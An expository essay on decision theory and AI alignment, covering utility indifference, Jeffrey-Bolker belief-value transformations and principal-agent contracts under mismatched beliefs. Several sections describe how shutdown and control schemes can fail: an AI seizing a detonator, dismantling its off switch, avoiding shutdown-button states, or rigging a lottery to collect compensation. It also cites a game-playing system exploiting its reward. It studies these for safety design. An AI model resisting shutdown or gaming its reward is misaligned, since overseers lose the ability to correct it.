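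Suppose the oracle assigns a one-in-a-million probability to somebody reading its answer even if the device erases it, perhaps because a technician has tapped the cable. When it writes the answer, it can ignore this possibility. Then it sees a newspaper quoting its forecast. The probability that the answer got through normally was 0.99, while the probability that the device erased it and a technician leaked it was 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. The oracle correctly calculates that the ordinary explanation is 99 million times as likely. But its actions can't affect its utility if the ordinary explanation is true, so it plans as if the cable had been tapped.

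In a debate with Armstrong about the proposal, a commenter objected that if an oracle that really believed in the erasure would conclude that some mysterious process had revealed its answer, then one that only acts as if it believed in the erasure will act on that conclusion too. Armstrong agreed, and said that what mattered was that the oracle would behave as intended until it saw such evidence. Since it is an oracle, its operators can switch it off or reset it before then. Another critic thought the definition of erasure was probably too strict, because the oracle might still care about worlds where its message doesn't count as read but influences people anyway.

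Armstrong also describes a version of the trick for an AI that keeps running. Suppose its designers want it to act as if a second AI will stay switched off, although they are about to switch that AI on with a code of 100 binary digits. They send the code down a wire through a noisy gas, where random collisions have a minute chance of overwriting it with random digits. The first AI has constant utility in every world where this doesn't happen. In the remaining worlds, the random digits have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the code, so the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off.

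The code then arrives intact, as the first AI and everyone else expected. The only worlds that still matter to that AI are those where the collisions replaced the code with an identical copy. Armstrong calls this a false thermodynamic miracle, because the AI acts as if an astonishing coincidence had occurred when the signal simply travelled down the wire. The AI can predict that it will almost certainly have to reverse its plans, but it makes them anyway, because in nearly all the worlds where it reverses them, its acts don't affect its utility.

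### The agent indifferent to Kennedy's assassination

Another participant in the debate imagined an AI whose utility is constant across all worlds in which President Kennedy was assassinated. The AI therefore plans for worlds where he survived, but given the evidence, these must look almost exactly like the real one. Perhaps an extraordinarily effective conspiracy faked his death, or perhaps he did die and there is some way to change that. Changing it would require very strange physics, but the evidence has made a conspiracy wildly improbable too. If the AI saw even a tiny chance of influencing whether Kennedy was assassinated, it might be extremely keen to try.

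*JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent that assigns the assassination a prior probability of zero. If this agent had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. Afterwards it would insist that the films were fake and the body was a double's. But as its attempts to expose the conspiracy failed, it would come to expect new evidence to support the official story too. Eventually it might decide that Lee Harvey Oswald missed and that the president's head exploded at the same moment for unrelated reasons. It would then expect almost the same future as everyone else. Armstrong concludes that evidence can negate a zero prior in practice, though not in theory, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control an agent forever by giving it a false belief.

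The agent with the zero prior behaves normally, while the other might try to change the past. One reason is that Armstrong's agent treats the assassination as something it can't affect. The other agent gives some probability to changing it, so it has to compare the worlds where Kennedy survived with the worlds where he died. Its designer may have thought that the constant utility in the worlds where he died could be any number.

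### Where utility has its zero

The effect of multiplying a utility by anything other than one depends on where its zero is, and the zero is normally arbitrary. Similarly, doubling a temperature of 10 degrees gives different results in Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to *Utility vs Probability*, this doesn't matter as long as the agent can't affect the event, because only the differences between its options count. If it can affect the event, the choice of zero matters a great deal.

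The table shows what the bank oracle's options are worth to it if the constant utility for answers that get through is 0, 80 or 100.

| | Constant of 0 | Constant of 80 | Constant of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm forecast, device left alone | 0.8 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Alarming forecast, device left alone | 0.05 | 79.25 | 99.05 |
| Calm forecast, device rigged to erase everything | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Calm forecast, device disabled | 0 | 80 | 100 |

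As long as the oracle leaves the device alone, it prefers the calm forecast by 0.75 whatever the constant is. But if it can tamper with the device, a constant of 0 gives it a strong reason to have every answer erased, and a constant of 100 gives it a reason to make sure every answer gets through. With a constant of 80, it gains nothing from tampering if it gives the calm forecast.

A constant of 80 still leaves a loophole. An oracle that disables the device gets 80 even if it gives the alarming forecast, so its reward no longer favours the calm one. To close the loophole, the constant would have to be 5 after an alarming forecast and 80 after a calm one.

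### Balancing the two branches

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already set out a general way of doing this. It starts with a person who watches an AI and keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosion without having to understand the rest of its utility function.

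His method groups together all worlds with the same history up to a random event. In the worlds of each group where the event happens, the utility becomes

u'(w) = u(w) − E(u | event) + E(u | no event)

Here w is a world, and the two expectations are the values of u the agent would expect, given that history, if it knew the event would or wouldn't happen. The average of u(w) over the worlds where the event happens is E(u | event), which cancels the second term, so u' has the same average whether or not the event happens.

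For the bank oracle, the event is the answer getting through, and the history includes the answer. A calm forecast is worth 80 either way, so it needs no adjustment. An alarming forecast is worth 99 if it gets through and 5 if it doesn't, so the formula subtracts 94 whenever it gets through. The calm forecast is then worth 80 and the alarming one 5, whatever the oracle does to the device.

The formula only shifts the utilities in each branch, so the differences within a branch remain. Once the answer has got through, the oracle returns to maximising its original utility in the real world, and doesn't plan for tapped cables. But its original incentives also return, so if it had given an alarming forecast, the bank's failure would now raise its utility.

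Adding the right constant requires access to the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the designer underestimates how easily people panic and thinks an alarming forecast that gets through would score only 10. The designer then subtracts 5 instead of 94. The oracle, which predicts the public's reaction more accurately, still values the alarming forecast at about 93 and gives it. Multiplying by zero avoids this problem because it needs no estimate of anyone's beliefs.

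Balancing the branches on average is also not enough. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of a coin flip on which someone the AI dislikes might bet. The AI may have no preference between heads and tails beforehand, but it prefers tails once that person bets on heads. The adjustment must therefore balance the branches after anything that could happen before the flip.

Armstrong thinks humans probably can't sort possible worlds into the necessary groups. The AI would be better at it, but letting it do the sorting could be dangerous. It can start with coarse groups and refine them later without making the earlier calculations wrong. He recommends using a quantum measurement for the event, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. If the AI could work out in advance that the event was certain, it would have to calculate its expected utility in impossible worlds, which means dividing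 zero by zero.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows what can go wrong if the calculation starts too late. In its "very naive" version, an AI that shuts down gets the reward it would expect once it has reached a state where humans can press the button. The AI may still avoid such states altogether, or turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests basing the reward on what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown.

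Even a correctly balanced AI has no reason to protect its off switch. Armstrong warns that it might dismantle the switch for raw materials, so designers need other safeguards. The direction of the adjustment also matters. If the designer had instead changed the utility of erased answers to match that of delivered answers, the oracle would act as if people always read its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the term "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* for an agent acting as if an event could never happen. They distinguish it from making an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event, and from replacing one reward with another. Armstrong handles replacement with a similar formula, which compensates the agent for the utility it is about to lose. Until the change, the agent acts as if its current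 utility will last forever, so it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a slight gain in that utility.

Balancing the branches also doesn't help if the agent can arrange when the event happens. Suppose the event is a press of the off switch, and the AI is compensated with whatever it would expect to receive if the switch weren't pressed. It could buy a lottery ticket and build a machine that presses the switch unless the ticket wins. The switch would then go unpressed only if the ticket won, so when the ticket lost, the AI would receive the value of the jackpot as compensation. A random event on the wire prevents this scheme, provided the AI can't influence that event.

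The AI would still accept terrible bets on the random event. If it acts as if the shutdown signal will fail, it will stake everything it owns on that failure at ten-to-one odds, even though it knows it will almost certainly lose.

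## An agent that ranks its own acts alongside other events

In the corrections so far, the agent gave probabilities to frost, to a coin's bias or to the erasure of a message, but not to its own acts, which were the options open to it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this distinction in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In his theory an agent has a probability for "I cover the trees" just as it has one for "there is frost tonight", and it ranks both on the same scale. Changed values can still make up for wrong probabilities in such an agent, but only if the probabilities are wrong in a particular way.

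### Values for propositions

A proposition is a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. Its value is the average value of those worlds, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A) × V(w)

Here w stands for a world, and the sum covers the worlds in A. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the idea with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these outcomes are. If a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −40 with it, and the chance of cramp is one in ten, then "I have a swim" is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave the theory its axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones like this,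 so the value of any proposition depends on the agent's beliefs.

Savage's agent has to rank every way of attaching consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defence of Jeffrey's approach, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it thinks possible, using the probabilities it actually assigns them. This leaves an observer with fewer preferences from which to infer the agent's probabilities. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey gave this as the reason their theory determines probabilities less tightly than Savage's.

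### The transformation that keeps every ranking

Let P and V be the designer's probabilities and intended values for all propositions, and let P' and V' be the agent's own probabilities and its changed values. Both pairs rank every proposition alike if

P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants, ad − bc is positive, and cV(A) + d is positive for every proposition. For the new probabilities to sum to one, cV + d must also equal one for the proposition that is true in every world. Bolker proved that no other pair will do, a result that Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates.

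A little algebra shows why the ranking survives:

V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d) × (cV(B) + d)]

Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A has a higher new value than B exactly when it had a higher old value.

Suppose there are three worlds, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 2, −1 and −3.5. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 1. The table lists every proposition about these worlds from best to worst.

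| Proposition | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| World 1 or 2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| World 1 or 3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.24 | −1.25 |
| World 2 or 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.3 | −3.33 |
| World 3 | 0.2 | −3.5 | 0.06 | −11.67 |

For "world 1 or 3", the designer computes an expected utility of (0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3.5)/0.7 = 0.43, and the agent computes (0.7 × 1.43 − 0.06 × 11.67)/0.76 = 0.39. For "world 2 or 3", the designer gets −2 and the agent gets −3.33. The agent is more optimistic, giving the worst world a probability of 6% instead of 20%, but its utility for that world is more than three times as negative.

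The ranking also survives new evidence. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* shows that if the worlds keep their values, the value of A after the agent learns B is the value that "A and B" had before. Learning B therefore removes some propositions from the ranking without reordering the rest. If world 1 turns out not to be the real one, the designer gives worlds 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the agent gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both still rank world 2 above "world 2 or 3", and "world 2 or 3" above world 3, because the changed values still compensate for the difference in probabilities.

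Jeffrey liked to set the value of the certainly true proposition to zero, so that good news has a positive value and bad news a negative one. Keeping it at zero after the agent learns something means shifting every value by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking.

### Which wrong priors fit

If the certain proposition keeps a value of zero, b must be 0 and d must be 1. The constant a only sets the unit of value, so c is the only parameter that affects the probabilities. In the example, c must lie between −0.5 and about 0.29, or some world would get a probability of zero or less. At c = −0.4 the agent is a pessimist, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.42 and 0.48 and values of 10, −0.71 and −1.46. The agent's probability for world 1 fixes c, which then fixes its probabilities for the other two worlds, and most wrong priors don't fit this pattern.

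The multiplier on a proposition's probability depends only on the proposition's value, so any two equally good propositions have the same multiplier. If the designer thinks two such propositions are equally likely and the agent thinks one is twice as likely as the other, no change of values will restore the full ranking.

Changing an agent's utilities sometimes can't make up for a wrong prior. Suppose a parcel contains a watch with probability 0.1, a book with probability 0.6, or nothing with probability 0.3, and these are worth 30, 20 and 0. "It isn't the book" is worth 0.1 × 30/0.4 = 7.5, because the parcel is then probably empty, while "it isn't the watch" is worth 0.6 × 20/0.9 = 13.3. An agent that thinks all three outcomes equally likely, and values the watch above the book, must prefer "it isn't the book", whatever numbers the designer chooses. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision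 theory on the forum LessWrong, used a similar example to show that, for a fixed prior, no utility function can produce some rankings.

The correction factor P/P' still makes the agent's products of probability and value match the designer's in every world. But the designer then divides the total for A by P(A), while the agent divides it by P'(A), so they can assign A different values. This mismatch doesn't arise in Savage's theory, where every act is averaged over the same states, whose probabilities sum to one.

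With only three worlds, there are seven propositions to rank, and some probabilities outside Bolker's family also give the right order. Bolker excludes them in his theorem by assuming that propositions can always be divided further.

If the values are unbounded both above and below, no wrong prior fits. Any c other than zero would make cV + d negative for some proposition, so c must be zero and the probabilities can't change. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks rational agents should never have such values, because they lead to paradoxes like the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. Broome points out that the game requires assigning artificially chosen probabilities to its outcomes, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow. Values that are unbounded in only one direction are less unusual, since the transformation can always make them bounded.

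A critic of Nesov's argument objected that most propositions, such as "it isn't the book", are not acts the agent can choose. If only its acts matter, the critic argued, changed values may be able to produce any ranking of them under a given prior. The objection is fair if a designer only wants the right choice from a known list of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that Jeffrey's formula agrees with Savage's when acts carry no information about the states and each act has a definite outcome in each state. In that case, the designer can use the freer correction by state. But the full ranking matters to a designer who doesn't know which propositions the agent will later be able to make true.

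### Acts as evidence about the world

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, building on an idea from his colleague Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability, and its height is the probability times the value, so its slope is the value. Joining two propositions that can't both be true means laying their arrows end to end. Rotating the picture changes every length and height but keeps the arrows in the same order, provided they all still point to the right. The rotation mixes probability and value in the same way as Bolker's formulas.

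Demski's example is a traveller who can take a left or a right path and doesn't yet know which it will be. There are two equally likely worlds. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Going left is therefore worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees. Setting c to −0.5 has a similar effect and gives simpler numbers:

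| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Left World if the traveller goes left | 50% | 29% |
| Probability of Left World if the traveller goes right | 50% | 67% |
| Value of the golden city | 1 | 2 |
| Value of going left | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Value of going right | −0.25 | −0.22 |

The traveller now has a kind of superstition, treating going left as a sign of being in the world where left is the wrong way, but the city's higher value makes up for this. Demski found the correlation between act and world surprising and had no good intuitive explanation of what the agent would be thinking. Because of this correlation, Bolker's family generally excludes the ordinary mistakes in the earlier examples, where an agent misjudges a state about which its acts give no evidence.

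The traveller's probability of going left has also dropped, from 50% to 44%. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that someone freely deciding what to do shouldn't give probabilities to their own options. If they are right, the probabilities the transformation starts from don't exist.

Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions by how welcome the news of them would be, which may be a poor guide to choice. Broome describes two twins who dislike each other but think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the twins make the same choice nine times in ten. Then "I act nicely" is worth 4.5 and "I act nastily" only 1.6, although each twin gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by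 what it brings about, conclude that following Jeffrey's theory leads to the wrong choice here. Broome accepts that they may be right, but argues that the theory still works as an account of value, since learning that they were going to act nicely would be good news for either twin.

This matters for the repair because the transformation can change the choices of an agent that follows causal decision theory. Suppose a risky path is worth 1 in Left World and −0.8 in Right World, a safe path is worth −0.1 in both, and all four combinations are equally likely. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the risky path, which is worth 0.1 on average. After the transformation with c = 0.8, evidential decision theory still recommends it, at 0.09 against −0.11 for the safe path. But a causal agent uses the new probabilities of Left World and Right World, 0.68 and 0.32, for both paths, so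 it values the risky path at −0.33 and takes the safe one.

### Whether beliefs and values are really separate

In 2009 Nesov rewrote expected utility using two probability distributions and no utility function. In the example with three worlds, adding 5 to each value and dividing by 5 gives 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.7, 0.24 and 0.06, which also sum to one. Dividing a proposition's probability in this new distribution by its probability in the old one ranks all propositions correctly. The new distribution is also the optimist's P' in the table above, so the optimist's probability for each world is the designer's probability multiplied by the designer's rescaled value.

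Nesov concluded that an agent's prior is part of its preferences, and that nobody can settle in general which prior is right without also settling what is valuable. Later that year the computer scientist Wei Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why people's preferences split into beliefs and values the way they do. He thought we couldn't yet rule out that the split was an accident of human evolution.

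He cared about the answer because people treat the two halves, beliefs and values, differently. In coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI would work out what an ideal humanity would prefer, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones, but it would treat their values with much more respect. Suppose someone has the preferences in the table, and the AI knows that worlds 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the AI takes V to be the person's values, "world 1 or 3" is worth −0.75, much the same scale as before but better than world 2 at −1. If it takes V' instead, "world 1 or 3" is worth −5.12, much worse than world 2 at −1.25. V and V' gave identical preferences before the correction, so the AI can't use those preferences to determine which answer is right.

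A comment on Wei Dai's post suggests a practical reason to prefer a particular split between prior and utility. If people share a prior and differ only in their values, someone who knows a subject well can tell others their conclusions, and anyone who trusts them can adopt these without going through the raw evidence. The optimist's 70% would be useless to a listener with other values, because part of it comes from how much the optimist likes world 1. If similar situations keep arising, people can also check whether 50% or 70% was the better estimate by counting how often world 1 occurs.

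*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the ambiguity as a formal version of the familiar difficulty of inferring beliefs from behaviour. Joyce goes further and argues that an agent can have beliefs its preferences don't reveal. In the three-world example, the same preferences fit both an optimist who thinks world 2 is more likely than world 3 and a pessimist who thinks the reverse. If agents had only the beliefs their preferences forced on them, an agent with these preferences could have no opinion about which world is more likely, but it could acquire one just by coming to feel more strongly about good and bad outcomes. Joyce thinks this is absurd. He says a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

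Joyce therefore wants separate rules for rational belief. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) starts with two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what it thinks more likely. If both satisfy his axioms, the probabilities are unique, and so are the values once someone picks a zero and a unit. The ambiguity that Nesov and Wei Dai describe exists for an observer who knows only the agent's preferences. An observer who also knew which of worlds 2 and 3 the agent thought more likely could tell the optimist from the pessimist.

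## A boat owner who misjudges what his skipper believes

A changed utility that cancels a wrong prior still cancels it after new evidence, as in the coin example, provided the agent's acts don't affect the states. But many acts do affect them. People train for races and see doctors to change the odds. In an appendix to his 2007 paper, Karni gives the example of a boat owner and his skipper. The owner attributes the wrong probabilities and the wrong utilities to the skipper, and can predict every choice the skipper would make today only because these errors cancel out. The errors stop cancelling when a rival boat drops out of the race.

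### The contract that works

Three boats, x, y and z, enter a regatta that pays 1,000 for first place, 500 for second and nothing for third. The owner of x hires a skipper, who can train the crew hard or lightly. The owner can't watch the training, so he has to make hard training worthwhile by tying the skipper's pay to where the boat finishes. Economists call the owner the principal and the skipper the agent.

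Hard training lowers the skipper's utility by 0.1, and light training doesn't lower it at all. He turns down any contract worth less than 11.833 to him. The owner thinks that pay of w is worth √w to the skipper wherever the boat finishes. He also wrongly assumes that the skipper agrees with him about the odds. Karni says this assumption, called a common prior, pervades the theory of such contracts.

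| Probability of finishing | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, light training | 25% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Owner, hard training | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Skipper, light training | 6.6% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Skipper, hard training | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The skipper is far more pessimistic than the owner. He also cares about winning, so the same pay gives him four times as much utility after a first place as after a second, and more than five times as much as after a third. Hard training reduces the utility he gets from any pay by about 42%, in addition to the fixed loss of 0.1. Karni chose these numbers so that their effects cancel exactly. Whatever pay the owner offers for each place, the skipper values each kind of training just as the owner predicts, so no offer made at this stage could reveal the mistake.

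The owner offers 144.26 for first place, 137.82 for second and 139.65 for third. He wants hard and light training to be worth the same to the skipper, 11.833, because an indifferent agent is usually assumed to do what the principal wants. With the payments as printed, light training is worth 11.840, so the skipper would train lightly. Karni seems to have swapped the payments for second and third place, since switching them makes both kinds of training worth 11.833. The slip doesn't affect the rest of the example. The owner expects to keep 607.58 after paying the skipper, compared with 276.65 if he paid a flat wage and accepted light training.

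### The contract that fails

Before training begins, z withdraws. The rules place it third, so x will finish first or second, and the owner and skipper need a new contract. Both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, keeping only the finishing orders in which z comes last. The owner now gives x an 80% chance of winning with hard training and 42.9% with light training. He offers 143.69 for first place and 137.31 for second, which by his calculation again makes both kinds of training worth 11.833 to the skipper. He expects to keep 757.6.

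The skipper believes he has a 50% chance of winning if he trains hard and a 15.8% chance if he trains lightly. At these odds, light training is worth 16.591 to him, so he accepts the contract. Hard training is worth only 16.474, so he trains lightly. The owner's expected profit, calculated from the owner's probabilities, falls to about 574, no better than if he had paid a flat wage and settled for light training. If the owner had known what the skipper believed, he could have got hard training by raising the pay for first place to about 149.3.

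Karni explains that the skipper thinks hard training mostly turns third places into firsts and does little to turn seconds into firsts, so he responds less to incentives once third place is impossible. This can't be the whole explanation, because the withdrawal increases the effect of hard training on his chance of winning from 23 percentage points to 34.

Hard training also makes the skipper enjoy his pay 42% less. In the original race, the better results he expects from hard training would raise the utility of a flat wage by 71.2%, which exactly offsets this loss. After the withdrawal, they would raise it by only 69.6%, while the loss stays the same. Hard training therefore falls short by about 1% of a wage worth more than 16 to him, or about 0.16, which is more than the extra pay for winning adds. He would now prefer light training even without the fixed cost of 0.1.

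### An extra factor for each act

Write p(i|a) for the owner's probability that the boat finishes in place i after training a, and q(i|a) for the skipper's. In Karni's example they are related by

q(i|a) = g(i) × p(i|a) / G(a), where G(a) = Σ g(i) × p(i|a)

Here g(i) is a positive number for each place, about 6.03 for first, 24.13 for second and 32.18 for third. The larger numbers for the worse places make the skipper pessimistic. G(a) is the average of g under the owner's probabilities for that kind of training.

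Cancelling q requires multiplying the utility by p(i|a)/q(i|a), which equals G(a)/g(i). Dividing by g(i) is a correction by state, as in the earlier examples. Multiplying by G(a) is new, and is needed because the probabilities have to sum to one separately for each act. If training didn't affect the odds, G(a) would be the same for both kinds of training and could be dropped.

Now suppose evidence x arrives, and both men agree on its likelihood given each finishing order. The average of g becomes G(a|x) = Σ g(i) × p(i|a,x), but the skipper's utility still contains the old G(a). His expected utility from pay, where u(i) is what the owner thinks the pay for place i is worth to him, is therefore

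[G(a)/G(a|x)] × Σ p(i|a,x) × u(i)

The table applies this to the second contract.

| | Light training | Hard training |
|---|---|---|
| G before the withdrawal | 22.96 | 13.41 |
| G after the withdrawal | 16.38 | 9.65 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.402 | 1.389 |
| Utility of the pay, as the owner sees it | 11.833 | 11.933 |
| Utility of the pay to the skipper | 16.591 | 16.574 |
| After the fixed cost of training | 16.591 | 16.474 |

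The ratio is the owner's earlier probability for the evidence divided by the skipper's. If x trained lightly, the owner gave z a 29.2% chance of finishing third and the skipper gave it 20.8%, so the ratio is 1.402. With hard training, the figures were 41.7% and 30%. This ratio appeared in the coin example as P(x)/Q(x), but there it was the same for every act and so couldn't affect their ranking. Here, for a given level of training, the skipper still ranks pay offers as the owner predicts, and the owner goes wrong only when he compares hard training with light.

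One might object that both men treat the withdrawal as if they had learned that z would finish last, which is more likely if x trains hard. But z withdrew before the training began, so the withdrawal can't have depended on how x trained. Suppose both men instead cross z out of every finishing order and look at whether x or y is ahead. The owner would then offer about 144.2 for first place and 137.1 for second. The skipper would get about 19.5 from light training and 15.5 from hard, which would make the owner's mistake even more serious.

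A designer could create the same problem on purpose by taking an agent with the skipper's pessimism and adding the skipper's tastes to offset it. The agent would pass any test that didn't involve new evidence. To keep the correction exact, the designer would have to replace G(a) with G(a|x) after each new piece of evidence.

### When choices reveal the probabilities

The skipper's choice of light training after the withdrawal is evidence about what he believes. Karni proves that choices like this can identify an agent's probabilities completely, which isn't possible in Savage's theory.

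In his theory, an agent chooses an act together with a bet on the outcome. For example, someone might start a diet to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also take out life insurance. An observer knows which combinations the agent prefers before seeing any evidence and after seeing each possible piece of evidence. The agent is Bayesian, so evidence changes its probabilities but not its tastes. If the evidence is rich enough, only one set of probabilities for the outcomes of each act fits all these preferences.

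"Rich enough" means that for every g that varies across outcomes, there is a piece of evidence x for which G(a)/G(a|x) is at least 1 for one act and below 1 for another. Any rival set of probabilities will then predict a wrong choice somewhere. The withdrawal of z doesn't meet this condition by itself, since both ratios are above 1, but it still exposes the owner's mistake. The condition is therefore sufficient for catching a wrong set of probabilities, but not always necessary.

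The likelihoods must also be known frequencies, as they were for Karni's urns. Another of his examples is a blood test in pregnancy. Doctors know how the results are distributed with and without Down syndrome, while the mother's probability for the condition depends on the age at which she chose to have a child. The agent must also be able to bet on every outcome. How strongly it prefers one payment to another, given an outcome, must not depend on what it did to bring it about.

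*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) drops the assumption that likelihoods are known. The agent chooses in advance an act and a bet for each possible observation, and the theory derives the agent's joint probabilities for observations and outcomes. For example, a woman might plan to have her ovaries removed if a genetic test shows a mutation that raises her risk of cancer. The surgery affects her chance of developing cancer but not whether she has the mutation. An insurer can also make the boat owner's mistake. After new information arrives, it may offer a policy that the customer accepts but that no longer gives the customer a reason to take the care the insurer wants.

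This version relies on what Karni calls constant utility bets, whose payments exactly offset how much the agent cares about the outcome. For the skipper, such a bet might pay 100 for first place, 1,600 for second and about 2,840 for third. He would then be equally happy with any result, so news about the race couldn't change how he compared the two kinds of training. An observer who found such payments would know how much more he enjoys money after a win, and could work out his probabilities from his other choices. Savage had to assume that equal payments form a constant utility bet, but in Karni's theory an observer can test this.

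There are other ways to recover beliefs, but none is standard. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) proposes one that doesn't need the agent to influence anything. In its example, a variant of Mr. Smith's case, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering but bets as if it were 90%, because money is worth far more to her if he recovers.

Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She cares whether her husband recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care whether the doctor was a charlatan. She can therefore bet on the doctor separately for the case where her husband recovers and the case where he doesn't. Within each case, a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the doctor was a charlatan.

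Suppose these bets show that she would give a 25% chance that the doctor is a charlatan if the patient recovers, and 56.25% if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the 50% chance she gives now, so she must think the patient has a 20% chance of recovery after hearing the prediction. If the doctor is a charlatan, the chance she gives to recovery is then 0.2 × 0.25/0.5, or 10%. Since a charlatan's prediction tells her nothing, 10% is also the chance she gave to recovery before she heard the prediction.

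### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The boat owner's problem resembles that of a designer choosing a reward for an AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every act in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because some circumstances are hard to foresee, describe or verify, and drafting can be too expensive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons, so designers should expect to misspecify them.

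Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention a boat race, a video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points and it learned to circle around the targets without ever finishing. Their main example is a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because courts, customs and the person's reputation add unwritten terms to the contract. They conclude that an AI will need some way to consult such norms too.

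The regatta shows a different problem, which a more complete contract wouldn't solve. Karni notes that the owner could foresee a withdrawal and negotiate both contracts at the start. Apart from the cost of drafting, nothing would change, because the owner would still be wrong about what the skipper believes and would write the same bad terms for the second race.

The same is true of selling the business to the agent, which economists consider the ideal solution when it is available. The agent then keeps all the profits and has every reason to choose the most productive act. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI is to give it the true human utility function. But an agent with the right utility function can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong, as the fruit farm's controller did.

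Their account does include planned renegotiation, where people leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later. Designers who deploy a system and revise its reward as they learn do something similar. Karni's example suggests that misjudging the system's beliefs is most likely to matter during these revisions. A reward's success so far is weak evidence that the designer understands why it worked, and a revision based on the wrong explanation can fail immediately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worry more about a very capable system that resists revision and might have to be "bought out" of its first reward. The skipper's case is simpler because he willingly accepts the new terms and then does what the owner was trying to prevent.

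In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. They define a contract as an action by the model together with a reward function that scores its response to a prompt. The model counts as accepting the contract if training makes it produce the desired responses, and as rejecting it otherwise. They argue that the contract will always be incomplete because no reward can cover every prompt and terms such as "harmful" depend on context. They also warn against taking the metaphor too literally, because it implies that alignment is an agreement between two well-defined parties and leaves out everyone else whose values are at stake.

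The metaphor also leaves out the model's probabilities. The reward depends on the prompt and the response, and the action is a distribution over responses. Two models could give the same responses in training for different reasons, and nothing in the contract would distinguish them. The same is true of the real skipper and the one his employer imagined. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework, and turns reward design into an optimisation problem with a principal and an agent.

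### Offering bets to an AI system

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who allows for an agent's wrong beliefs. The agent has a mistaken model of how its actions change its surroundings, while the principal knows the truth. For each action, the principal finds the payments that would make the agent prefer it, given the agent's beliefs, at the lowest expected cost under the true probabilities. In simulations with random environments, the principal promised more than it would have to an agent with accurate beliefs, but it paid out less and ended up better off because the agent overestimated how often it would collect.

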